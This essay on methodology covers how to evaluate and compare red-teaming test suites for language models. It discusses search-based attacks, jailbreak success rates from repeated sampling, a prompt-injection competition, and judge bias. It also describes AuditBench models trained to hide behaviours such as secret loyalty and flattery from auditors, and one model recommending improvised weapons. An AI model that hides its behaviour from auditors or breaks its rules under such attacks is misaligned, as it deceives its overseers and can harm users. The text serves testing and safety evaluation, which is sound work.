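The program finds whatever the score rewards, which may not be what the tester wants. In the Gemma study, a relevant but harmless reply scored 0.3 out of 1. In every generation, more than half of the kept attacks that avoided a refusal produced a harmless reply. The first Go adversary won by getting KataGo to pass, which was a real win under the rules but is weak evidence of how well KataGo judges a fight.

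A search program can't tell which attempts are better if they all get the same score. In the companion study, Mitra scored replies by looking for refusal phrases, and no kind of attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above the same middling value. A more detailed score might have shown which attacks were closer to succeeding. For the car-wash question, the probability that a model gives to "walk" would guide a search better than a pass or fail, if the developer makes that probability available.

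Search programs also often return inputs that no user would type. Methods that use a model's internal values to choose each piece of text tend to produce gibberish, and many of the Gemma attacks replaced letters with other letters or symbols. Go's rules prevent this kind of nonsense because every move has to be legal, which is one reason searches on chatbots may not give similar results.

Whether strange inputs matter depends on who uses the system. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that large rings of stones rarely occur in games between people, but that a player can reliably create them with a simple strategy. An attacker can likewise paste gibberish into a chatbot. If ordinary users are the main concern, the tester can restrict the search program to plausible changes, or try to reproduce each failure in normal wording before adding it to the suite.

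## How can one tell whether a model would have written a given case?

When a person, a search program or another developer's model finds a case that the target model fails, a tester may want to know whether the model that usually writes the tests would have found it anyway. Suppose the case is the car-wash question, which a person posted online in February 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is both the target and the usual test writer. The tester first confirms that Sonnet 4.5 fails the question and names the failure mode, then checks whether the model writes a matching case, both without hints and with them.

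### Confirming the failure

A wrong answer key can make a correct reply look like a failure, and wrong keys are common even in widely used tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found rates of invalid questions ranging from 2% in MMLU Math to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

People should therefore check the answer key, but a simple vote may not settle it. Wunderlich reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive" over "walk" when asked the car-wash question, a better result than 48 of the 53 models he tested. *The Model Says Walk* required at least four of five raters to agree on the right action for each scenario in CORE-100, its collection of 100 paired scenarios, and also set minimum standards for confidence and naturalness. Five people drawn at random from Wunderlich's 10,000 would produce four or more votes for "drive" only about 56% of the time.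 "Drive" is still the right answer, because the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. Checkers should give reasons as well as votes, so that the tester can use the reasons to settle disagreements.

A model from the target's family is a poor substitute for these checkers because it may make the same mistake as the target and may also favour the target's answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured the second effect with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared pairs of answers from all four families and saw every pair in both orders. Each judge scored its own family's answers higher than the other three judges did on average, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Qwen's answers, for example, scored 0.620 out of 1 with the Qwen judge and an average of 0.544 with the others.

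This comparison uses the same answers and changes only the judge. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have made the Qwen judge look strongly biased (16 points) and the Yi judge unbiased (−0.4), mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The preference remained after the researchers adjusted for human verdicts, although the two human annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. The models are fairly old and the questions were open-ended, so the effect may differ in size for current models or exact answer keys. An outside judge matters most when the criteria for a correct answer leave room for interpretation.

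Telling a judge too much can also cause errors. In *The Model Says Walk*, a model judge that knew the hidden requirement marked nearly every correct answer wrong when the question no longer contained that requirement. A judge with similar information had agreed with human annotators on 89.7% of 300 replies, so good average agreement did not rule out this mistake.

The tester should also repeat the question. In Wunderlich's tests, GLM-4.7 failed on a single run but then answered correctly in six runs out of ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed every time when Jo asked the question alone, but answered correctly every time when the prompt included a role, details about the user and instructions for structured reasoning. The tester should therefore record the full prompt with each confirmed failure.

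### Naming the failure mode

Whether a model would have written a case depends on what counts as the same case. Few models would produce the exact car-wash question, with the same errand and distance. But most could probably write a question with a distracting detail, and *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* notes that researchers had already shown such details mislead models. A useful description of the case includes variants of the new failure but excludes failures that testers already knew about.

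*The Model Says Walk* helps find that middle ground. Its larger test set sorts unstated requirements into five kinds. One kind, called presence, requires something to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. Other kinds cover cases such as a shop that doesn't offer the necessary service or a tool that can't do the job. Fourteen models averaged 61.5% on presence questions and between 81.7% and 93.3% on the other four kinds. The description "ignores an unstated requirement" would therefore combine a frequent failure with several rarer ones.

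*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* uses a still broader term, "salience bias". Its test set, SaliTrap, contains impossible tasks such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, where the right response is to reject the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 30% of the traps that involved a missing prerequisite and 63% of those that involved a rule, such as offering a photograph of banknotes as payment. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, avoiding 53% and 46% respectively, so the term probably covers several failure modes.

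In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) automated the search for descriptions of this kind as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They searched for categories of user requests that lead a model to break a rule, such as "The assistant should not encourage or support illegal behavior." Each category is a list of attributes in plain language. One category that led GPT-4.1-Mini to break a rule described requests for prison survival tools, with brief descriptions and specific formatting. Some of the model's replies recommended improvised weapons and lockpicks, while another recommended mental resilience. Requests in the category often cause failures, but not every one has to.

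To score a category, a model wrote 16 requests that fitted it, the target answered them, and another model rated how badly each answer broke the rule. A filter gave the lowest score to requests that openly asked for bad behaviour. One of the two search methods took the five highest-scoring exchanges, asked a model what the requests had in common, and then tried subsets of those attributes. Dropping attributes shows which ones matter. For example, Rahn and colleagues found that a request for a technological timeline was far more likely to draw claims of AI supremacy if it was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

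A tester can do the same by hand with the car-wash question. The failure still occurs when the errand changes but weakens when the short distance is removed, so its description should mention a distracting detail rather than a car wash. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the right answer becomes "walk".

This last variant shows a possible weakness of automatic descriptions, such as the lists of tone, style, content and format attributes that Rahn and colleagues generated with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both versions ask whether to walk or drive, mention a car wash and give a short distance. A list of such attributes could miss whether the errand needs the car, the one difference that reverses the answer.

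For the worked example, the description could be "a conspicuous detail favours an option that leaves behind something the errand requires". The petrol and tyre questions match it, and the gift-card question doesn't. The tester should write down the description and some borderline examples before looking at the author's output. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to narrow the description until nothing matches.

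### Sampling the author

The tester can ask the model for test cases many times and look for a match. If 1,000 independent samples contain none, the model's rate of writing such cases is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 0.3% a batch that size would contain no match only 5% of the time. For *n* samples with no match, the limit is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same rule for side effects that don't appear in a trial, and warns that observing none doesn't prove that a treatment has none.

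A rate below 0.3% can still matter. A model that writes a matching case once in 1,000 attempts will leave it out of 37% of suites of 1,000 cases, so finding no match in one suite does not show that the model would never write one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) drew 100,000 queries independently from a single prompt to study rare replies. If a tester drew that many test cases and found no match, the upper limit on the rate would fall to 0.003%.

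This calculation requires independent samples. In 50 lists of 20 cases, each case can depend on the earlier ones in its list, so the 1,000 cases are not independent. The tester can instead count the lists that contain at least one match. If none of the 50 lists contains a match, the limit is about 6% of lists.

The limit also applies only to the prompt and settings that produced the samples. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) found that a model's successful attacks used more varied strategies when it wrote them in the role of an expert attacker. Without the role, the most frequent keywords in its successful attacks mostly reflected one style, historical scenarios. A tester making a general claim about the model should therefore try several reasonable prompts.

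The author model's training date matters too. A model trained after February 2026 may have read the car-wash question online and could reproduce it from memory. To learn whether models would have found the failure without that post, the tester needs an author model whose training data predate it, with web search switched off. Testing a newer model instead shows whether people still need to supply the case.

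Someone also has to recognise the matches. If a program overlooks one match in five, the limit for 1,000 samples rises from 0.3% to about 0.37%. A person who takes ten seconds per case can read all 1,000 in under three hours. For larger samples, a program can pick out likely matches, but people should check those and a random selection of the rest.

Such a program could start from SaliTrap's filters for removing duplicates, which compare scenario names, question wording, the stated reason each task is impossible, and the combination of tool, object and action. A tester looking for a shared failure mode would use the results differently. SaliTrap could count refuelling a car and washing it as separate cases because the actions differ, but both match the description in the worked example.

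### Giving hints in steps

If the model doesn't write a matching case, the tester can gradually give it more information. The steps below are a proposed procedure, not an established test. Each step should use the same model, settings and number of samples.

| Hint | Request to the author in the worked example | What a clear rise in matches suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Write a question that a chatbot is likely to get wrong." | The author can find the failure mode by itself, given enough samples |
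| Broad area | "Write one about everyday errands." | It needs direction, which a list of topics could supply |
| Description | "Write one in which a conspicuous detail favours an option that leaves behind something the errand requires." | It needs the idea but can turn it into a case |
| One example | The car-wash question, with a request for a different errand | It can vary a case but may not be able to build one from a description |

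If no hint produces a match, the failure mode is unreachable for that author within the budget and with those hints.

At every step, the tester should count matching inputs and correct answer keys separately, because a model may write the right question but give the wrong answer, "walk", as the key. The tester can then use the two counts and the hints to distinguish the three meanings of "no model would think to write it".

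Suppose that 1,000 samples at each step produce 0, 2, 140 and 610 matching inputs. The two matches after the second request are weak evidence that naming the area helped. If the area hint made no difference, two matches across the first two batches would both fall in the second batch one time in four. The description clearly helped, since the rate rose to 14%, more than 40 times the 0.3% limit without hints. The author mainly lacked the idea. If 60 of the 140 questions had "walk" as the key, the author would also need outside help with the answers.

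The area hint can make the model writing the tests look better than it is, because the tester chose the area after seeing the failure. Someone without the car-wash question would not have known to try errands. If errands were one of 50 topics on an existing list, a fair count of the samples needed would include those for the other 49. Using a list made before the failure was found also stops the tester from choosing a suspiciously narrow area.

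A longer request may change the author's output regardless of what it contains. CORE-100 handles a similar problem by comparing a helpful clause, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", with an irrelevant one about the couch's fabric cover. A tester can likewise add a control request with an unrelated hint of similar length.

Two projects suggest that models can often write such cases once people have identified the failure mode. The SaliTrap researchers gave a model the definition of a trap, examples written by experts, an underused tool or setting to include, and a list of earlier cases to avoid. Their full process, which also checked and rewrote the questions, produced 1,145 items. For CORE-100, Claude helped draft the scenarios after the researchers knew the failure mode, and 100 of the 141 candidates passed human checks. Neither project tested whether a model would have found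 the failure mode on its own.

A model that fails the car-wash question may still be able to write the correct answer key. In some SaliTrap replies, models noticed the problem but went along with the task anyway. The researchers found that these models could often state the relevant fact when the question left out the misleading task. Asking a model writing tests to name the hidden requirement before giving the answer might improve its answer keys, although the SaliTrap experiment did not involve writing tests.

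### Quicker measures that can mislead

Sampling takes time, so testers may prefer a single number for how unusual a case is. One option is the distance between its embedding and those of the author's own cases. Schaeffer and colleagues found that similarity thresholds have trouble separating different ideas on the same subject. With test cases, a small change in wording can also reverse the right answer, as changing "couch" to "lamp" does in one CORE-100 pair. Across all 100 pairs, the two versions differ in length by an average of a quarter of a word. This measure could easily count such a pair as duplicates, although only one version contains the hidden requirement. It could also place the car-wash question far from a question about another errand, even though both test the same failure mode.

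Another option is to measure the probability that the author model assigns to the text. A low probability can reflect an unfamiliar style, so it doesn't prove that the model would never write the case. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges gave each token (a word or part of a word) in their own family's answers about twice the probability of a token in other families' answers. If the same ratio held for a 30-token test question, a version from another family would be about a billion times less probable than one from the model's own family, even if both expressed the same idea.

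Any exact wording is also improbable, because a model can express one idea in many ways. The relevant figure is the total probability of all wordings that match the failure mode, which one can estimate by sampling. Jones and colleagues faced a similar problem with harmful replies. They used the probability of one specific reply because calculating it took little compute, but acknowledged that it might not reflect how often a model gives useful harmful information.

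Novelty scores usually compare a case with earlier cases, not with what a model can write. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how far attacks were from their starting prompts and from known attacks, and had experts rate novelty from 1 to 10. They reported 12 new attack patterns, but a language model had helped to generate the attacks, so "novel" here can't mean that no model would write them.

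A case can also be unusual without being important. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) includes a question about how to find out whether one's cat is a good friend. The target replied that cats can't be friends with humans because they aren't sentient, and the reply received a toxicity probability of 0.987. The reply is wrong about cats, but hardly toxic. None of the study's human participants drew a reply that scored above 0.5, but this is weaker evidence for automated testing if a harmless reply can score almost 1.

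## How can two test suites be compared fairly?

A company that already has a model-written suite may want to know whether a human-written one is worth the money. It can count the failure modes that each suite finds within the same budget, then estimate how many neither found. This is fairer than the simplest comparison, the success rate (the share of cases on which the target fails), because an author can raise that rate by repeating one trick.

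### Why success rates mislead

Security testers usually report an attack success rate. This is generally the share of goals that the attacker eventually achieves, such as getting the target to answer a particular harmful request, not the share of attempts that succeed. It therefore tends to rise with the number of attempts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examine an experiment on Llama 2, an older Meta model, in which a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival called GCG on 31%. These percentages don't show which method is better. Generation Exploitation collected 392 replies to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG spent 500 steps improving each attack and then collected a single reply. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful reply each time, at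 least one of 392 replies will be harmful 98% of the time.

Repetition alone can do nearly as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to a small version of Llama 2 fifty times, at a high temperature but without any trick, and got at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 attack methods also allowed about fifty attempts. The best method succeeded on 88% and most of the others on less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

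Two suites with the same success rate on a single attempt can have very different rates when each request is tried many times. For example, one suite might have 100 requests, of which 20 always succeed and 80 never do, while another has 100 requests that each succeed 20% of the time. Both have a 20% success rate with one attempt per request. If each request gets 49 attempts and one success is enough, the first suite's rate is still 20%, but the second's is almost 100%.

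The choice of goals also affects the comparison. Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one that asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests about politics a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A suite full of such requests will have a high success rate because the target is right to answer them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, points out that a model can also look robust simply by refusing everything sensitive. A suite should therefore include some harmless requests and count refusing them as a failure.

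A judge can create a difference where none exists. If the target really fails on a share α of the cases, the expected rate is

expected rate = (share of failures the judge catches) × α + (share of correct replies it marks as failures) × (1 − α)

Suppose the target fails on half the cases in each of two suites. On the first suite, the judge catches 76% of the failures and wrongly flags 16% of the correct replies. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both suites, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues give these rates for two targets, but the arithmetic is the same for two suites. This problem could arise when a search program writes one of the suites, because nonsense strings may draw rambling replies that the judge mistakes for harmful ones.

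Differences between the people who write the attacks can also distort the success rate. In the prompt-injection competition that Nasr and colleagues organised, participants attacked 30 combinations of model and scenario, each with and without a defence. In 17 of them, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 9.3% succeeded without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter that blocks suspicious text is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably comes from who took part in each challenge and what they had already learned. The prizes also affected the rates, because the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, which gave participants a reason to keep submitting after they had succeeded.

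Chouldechova and colleagues criticize only rates that people use for comparisons. Testers also attack models just to learn which failures are possible, and one confirmed example is enough to show that a failure is possible. A count of failure modes is based on such examples.

Success rates can still give some evidence of variety. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated failure-finding tool that found more clusters of failures in target models with higher error rates (correlation 0.864). But this compares several targets under one tool, so it doesn't show that the test author with the higher success rate on a single target finds more failure modes. A longer list of failures also gives a clustering program more to divide, which could itself increase the number of clusters.

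### Coverage and mutation scores are no substitute

When software testers have no list of known faults, they often compare suites by coverage, the share of a program's statements (single instructions) or branches (the alternative routes at each decision) that the tests run. They also deliberately introduce changes into the program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and compare suites by *mutation score*, the share of those changes that make at least one test fail.

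In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) checked whether these scores predict how many real bugs a suite finds. They used 318 Java methods and 11 models, as in their study of buggy prompts, and the models wrote more than 100,000 tests.

When the models wrote tests from bug-free code, branch coverage and mutation score were useful for comparing models. Models whose tests covered more branches found more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, and mutation score correlated just as strongly. Each correlation rests on only 13 points, which include two models run both with and without reasoning. Among suites by the same model, both scores correlated only weakly with the number of bugs found. Larger suites didn't reliably find more bugs either.

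When the prompt contained the buggy code, coverage was a poor way to compare even one model's tests with another's, because a test can run the faulty line and still accept the wrong result. Mutation testing doesn't apply here because it requires every test to pass on the original program, which rules out the tests that expose the bug.

Code coverage is even less informative for a chatbot. Every prompt runs much the same code, so two suites with different questions can have the same coverage. Counting how many topics on a list each suite covers is a rough equivalent, but a suite can cover every topic with questions that are easy for the target.

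### A blinded comparison with a control

It is better to count failure modes directly. The following procedure is a proposal that draws on the problems described above.

1. Fix the target's version, instructions and settings, and give every author the same description of it.
2. Set each author's budget in advance.
3. Keep the authors apart, so that no one sees another author's cases or ideas.
4. Run every case the same number of times. Have people confirm the failures and check a random sample of the passes from each suite, since the judge may miss more failures in one suite than in the other.
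5. Pool the confirmed failures, remove anything that identifies the author, and shuffle them.
6. Have at least two people group the failures into modes independently, and settle their disagreements before anyone reveals the sources.
7. Count the modes that only one suite found.

It is hard to give two test suites equal budgets. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing numbers of attempts, because a person's attempt takes much longer than a program's. Total cost, including wages, queries and judging, is a more practical basis. How testers spend the budget also matters. Stanford AIMS Lab compares fifty testers who each spend an hour on many kinds of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind. Both teams work for fifty hours, but the first covers more kinds of attack and the second finds harder cases.

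The same choice arises for programs. Nasr and colleagues' search program usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, so several short runs might have found more than one long run. A tester should record how the number of failure modes found grows with spending, because the suite that is better at $1,000 may not be better at $10,000.

Hiding the source of each test case is difficult because people, models and search programs write differently. Rewriting the cases would hide the style but could also stop them from triggering the failures. One check is to ask the people who grouped the failures to guess the source of each case. If they guess much better than chance, a second group can repeat the grouping from neutral summaries.

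The comparison also needs a control, because almost any extra suite will find something new. The natural control is a second suite from the original model, with the same budget as the human suite. Suppose the first model suite found 40 failure modes, and the two extra suites gave these invented results:

| | Human suite | Second model suite |
|---|---|---|
| Modes found | 25 | 40 |
| Modes already in the first model suite | 15 | 34 |
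| New modes | 10 | 6 |
| New modes missing from the other extra suite | 7 | 3 |

Without the control, the human suite would appear to add ten new modes. But another round with the model would have found six, so the advantage of using people is four. Seven modes appear in neither model suite, which makes them candidates for a shared blind spot. The model may still write tests for some of them, but too rarely for them to appear in two suites.

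These results could also be due to luck. Three of the new modes appear in both extra suites. Of the other ten, seven appear only in the human-written suite and three only in the model's. If each were equally likely to come from either suite, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three. A convincing comparison therefore needs several suites of each kind, preferably by different people, since one talented tester could make human authors look better than they are.

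Counting failure modes gives a clumsy joke the same weight as dangerous medical advice. Along with the number of vulnerabilities their system found within a fixed query budget, Wei and colleagues reported how severe the vulnerabilities were, how often each one recurred in independent trials, and the rate of false alarms, which experts estimated by checking a sample.

For a product, people should also rate how likely an ordinary user is to send something similar, again without knowing who wrote the case. The results should report severity and plausibility separately, because an attacker may use an input that no ordinary user would type. If most of the seven human-only modes were trivial and the three from the model were serious, a developer might reasonably prefer the second model suite.

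### Estimating what both suites missed

The counts so far leave out failure modes that neither suite found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called *capture–recapture*, also works with two test suites.

In the example, the first model suite found 40 modes, the human suite found 25, and 15 were in both. The human suite therefore found 15 of the model's 40 modes, or 37.5%. If the suites are independent, it should have found about the same share of all the modes, so its 25 modes would be about 37.5% of the total:

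estimated total = 40 × 25 / 15 ≈ 67

Together the suites found 40 + 25 − 15 = 50 modes, so about 17 remain unseen. The estimated total is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 83 if the suites had shared 12 modes and 56 if they had shared 18.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the target had another 30 failure modes that neither author could reach, the three counts would be the same and the estimate would still be 67. Differences in difficulty also lower the estimate, because both authors tend to find the easy modes. This increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it is.

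The control suite shows how large this error can be. The two model suites each found 40 failure modes and shared 34, which gives an estimated total of 40 × 40 / 34, or about 47. But the three suites in the example together found 53 different modes. Two suites from the same model are therefore a poor basis for deciding that testing is nearly complete.

The estimate is too high when the authors search in different places. Suppose a target has 60 failure modes, 30 in medicine and 30 in software. The model finds 10 of the medical modes and all 30 of the software ones. A doctor finds 21 of the medical modes and 4 of the software ones. If their finds are independent within each subject, they will share 7 medical modes and 4 software modes. The formula then gives 40 × 25 / 11, or about 91, instead of 60. Estimating each subject separately would remove this error, but only if the tester knows how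 the authors divided their attention.

### Using failures that appear only once

Another approach is to count how often each failure mode appears in a single collection. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapted this approach from ecology to software testing, with program behaviours in place of species. If many modes have appeared only once, there are probably more to find, but the test author is unlikely to find a new one soon when nearly all have appeared several times.

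The *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

chance of a new mode ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of failures and *f*₁ is the number of modes that have appeared exactly once. If 200 failures include 12 such modes, the chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is about 12/200, or 6%. If it took 5,000 test cases to produce those failures, the chance that the next test case will reveal a new mode is 12/5,000, or 0.24%.

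The *Chao estimator* gives the total number of modes. If the collection contains *S* different modes, and *f*₂ of them have appeared exactly twice, then

estimated total = *S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Suppose the 200 failures fall into 50 modes, with 12 seen once and 6 seen twice. The formula gives 50 + 0.995 × 144/12, or about 62. About 12 modes would remain unseen, and together they would account for 6% of the author's failures, or half a percent each on average. By a standard approximation, the 95% range for the 6% is about 1% to 11%, so these figures are rough even with 200 failures.

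Both formulas assume that the failures are random draws from one source and that the chance of drawing each mode stays about the same. Human testers easily violate these assumptions, because they learn from each attempt and try not to repeat themselves. Payment rules can have the same effect. If a bounty pays nothing for duplicates and people submit 50 failures, each in a different mode, the Good–Turing estimate is 100%. Anyone using these formulas has to keep the duplicates.

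The estimates also cover only what the author can produce. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses Chao's method to estimate how many useful prompt changes remain undiscovered, and notes that the result errs on the low side. A model that never writes questions about errands could have a Good–Turing estimate near zero and still miss the car-wash failure. The formulas can show when one author has little left to find, but they can't detect failures that the author's tests would never reach. Pooling failures from several authors widens the range of failure modes covered, but the result then applies to that particular mixture of authors.

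Böhme tested the estimates in a case where their assumptions hold only roughly. He ran the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing program for a week and counted the different paths that inputs took through the code. AFL makes new inputs from earlier ones that worked well, so the chance of finding each path changes over time.

After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice, so the estimated total number of paths was about 6,370. The estimate fell to about 5,200 after 24 hours and was 5,408 at the end of the week, when AFL had found 5,392 paths. The 24-hour estimate was therefore too low, and the 12-hour estimate was probably much too high. Across six programs, Böhme found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. But AFL generated 64 million inputs in the first 12 hours, far more than most collections of chatbot failures contain.

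With few observations, the estimates are much less stable. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a model answered the same question 15 times. It gave six different answers, three of which appeared once and two twice. The Good–Turing estimate was 3/15, or 20%, close to the researchers' assumed true value of 21%. If one fewer answer had appeared only once, the estimate would have been 13%. Chao's formula gave about two unseen answers, whereas the researchers had assumed 21 rare ones.

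A further problem is that if a tester checks the estimate after every batch and stops when it seems low enough, the final figure will tend to be too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance of an unseen failure, and the limit remains valid whenever the tester stops. The method also works when one session contains several failure modes, and counts the session as new if at least one of those modes is new.

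### Planted faults

Researchers can avoid estimating the total number of defects by planting the defects themselves. They train a model to have a particular defect, then give it to test authors who don't know what the defect is. If researchers plant 14 defects and an author finds 9, the detection rate is 9/14, or 64%. Some of the models should have no planted defect, so that an author who reports a problem in every model doesn't get a high score.

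Planted faults can also test capture–recapture estimates, because the true total is known. Suppose two suites find 8 and 6 of the 14 planted defects and share 5. Capture–recapture estimates the total as 8 × 6 / 5, or 9.6, which is about 30% too low for these authors and defects. The estimate may be similarly low for the same authors' natural failures, but only if the authors' blind spots overlap as much there.

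*AuditBench* is a public collection of this type, with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The behaviours include flattering users and secret loyalty to a country, and the models don't admit to them when asked directly. The researchers also built an automated investigator, a model that can use different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the target. This study mainly compares tools. To compare test authors, people, models and search programs would need to examine the same targets within the same budget, with a record of which behaviours each found. The behaviours should be new, because people may have read the published list and newer models may have been trained on it.

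A test author may find planted faults at a different rate from natural ones. In *AuditBench*, models that had learned a behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Further training to conceal the behaviour made the audits harder. If the detection rate depends on how the same kinds of behaviour were planted, no single rate can represent natural faults.

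The choice of faults adds another bias. Researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, which may favour human test authors and anyone who has read the same research.

Mutation testing also uses planted faults, so it gives some idea of how far they can be trusted. In Zhao and colleagues' replication, mutation scores from bug-free code were good at ranking models that differed in how many real bugs their tests found, but poor at distinguishing between suites by the same model. Planted behaviours in language models might likewise reveal large differences in skill but miss smaller ones, though this needs to be checked against natural failures.

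Failures that users report later can be used to compare two test suites. The tester saves both suites, collects confirmed reports for a few months, and counts how many of the reported failure modes each suite had already found. Neither suite's author could have chosen these failures, and some, unlike planted ones, may come from training that the target shares with its sibling models. The reports still won't cover every failure mode. The tester also has to exclude modes that the developer fixed because of either suite, or record them separately, since users would no longer encounter them.
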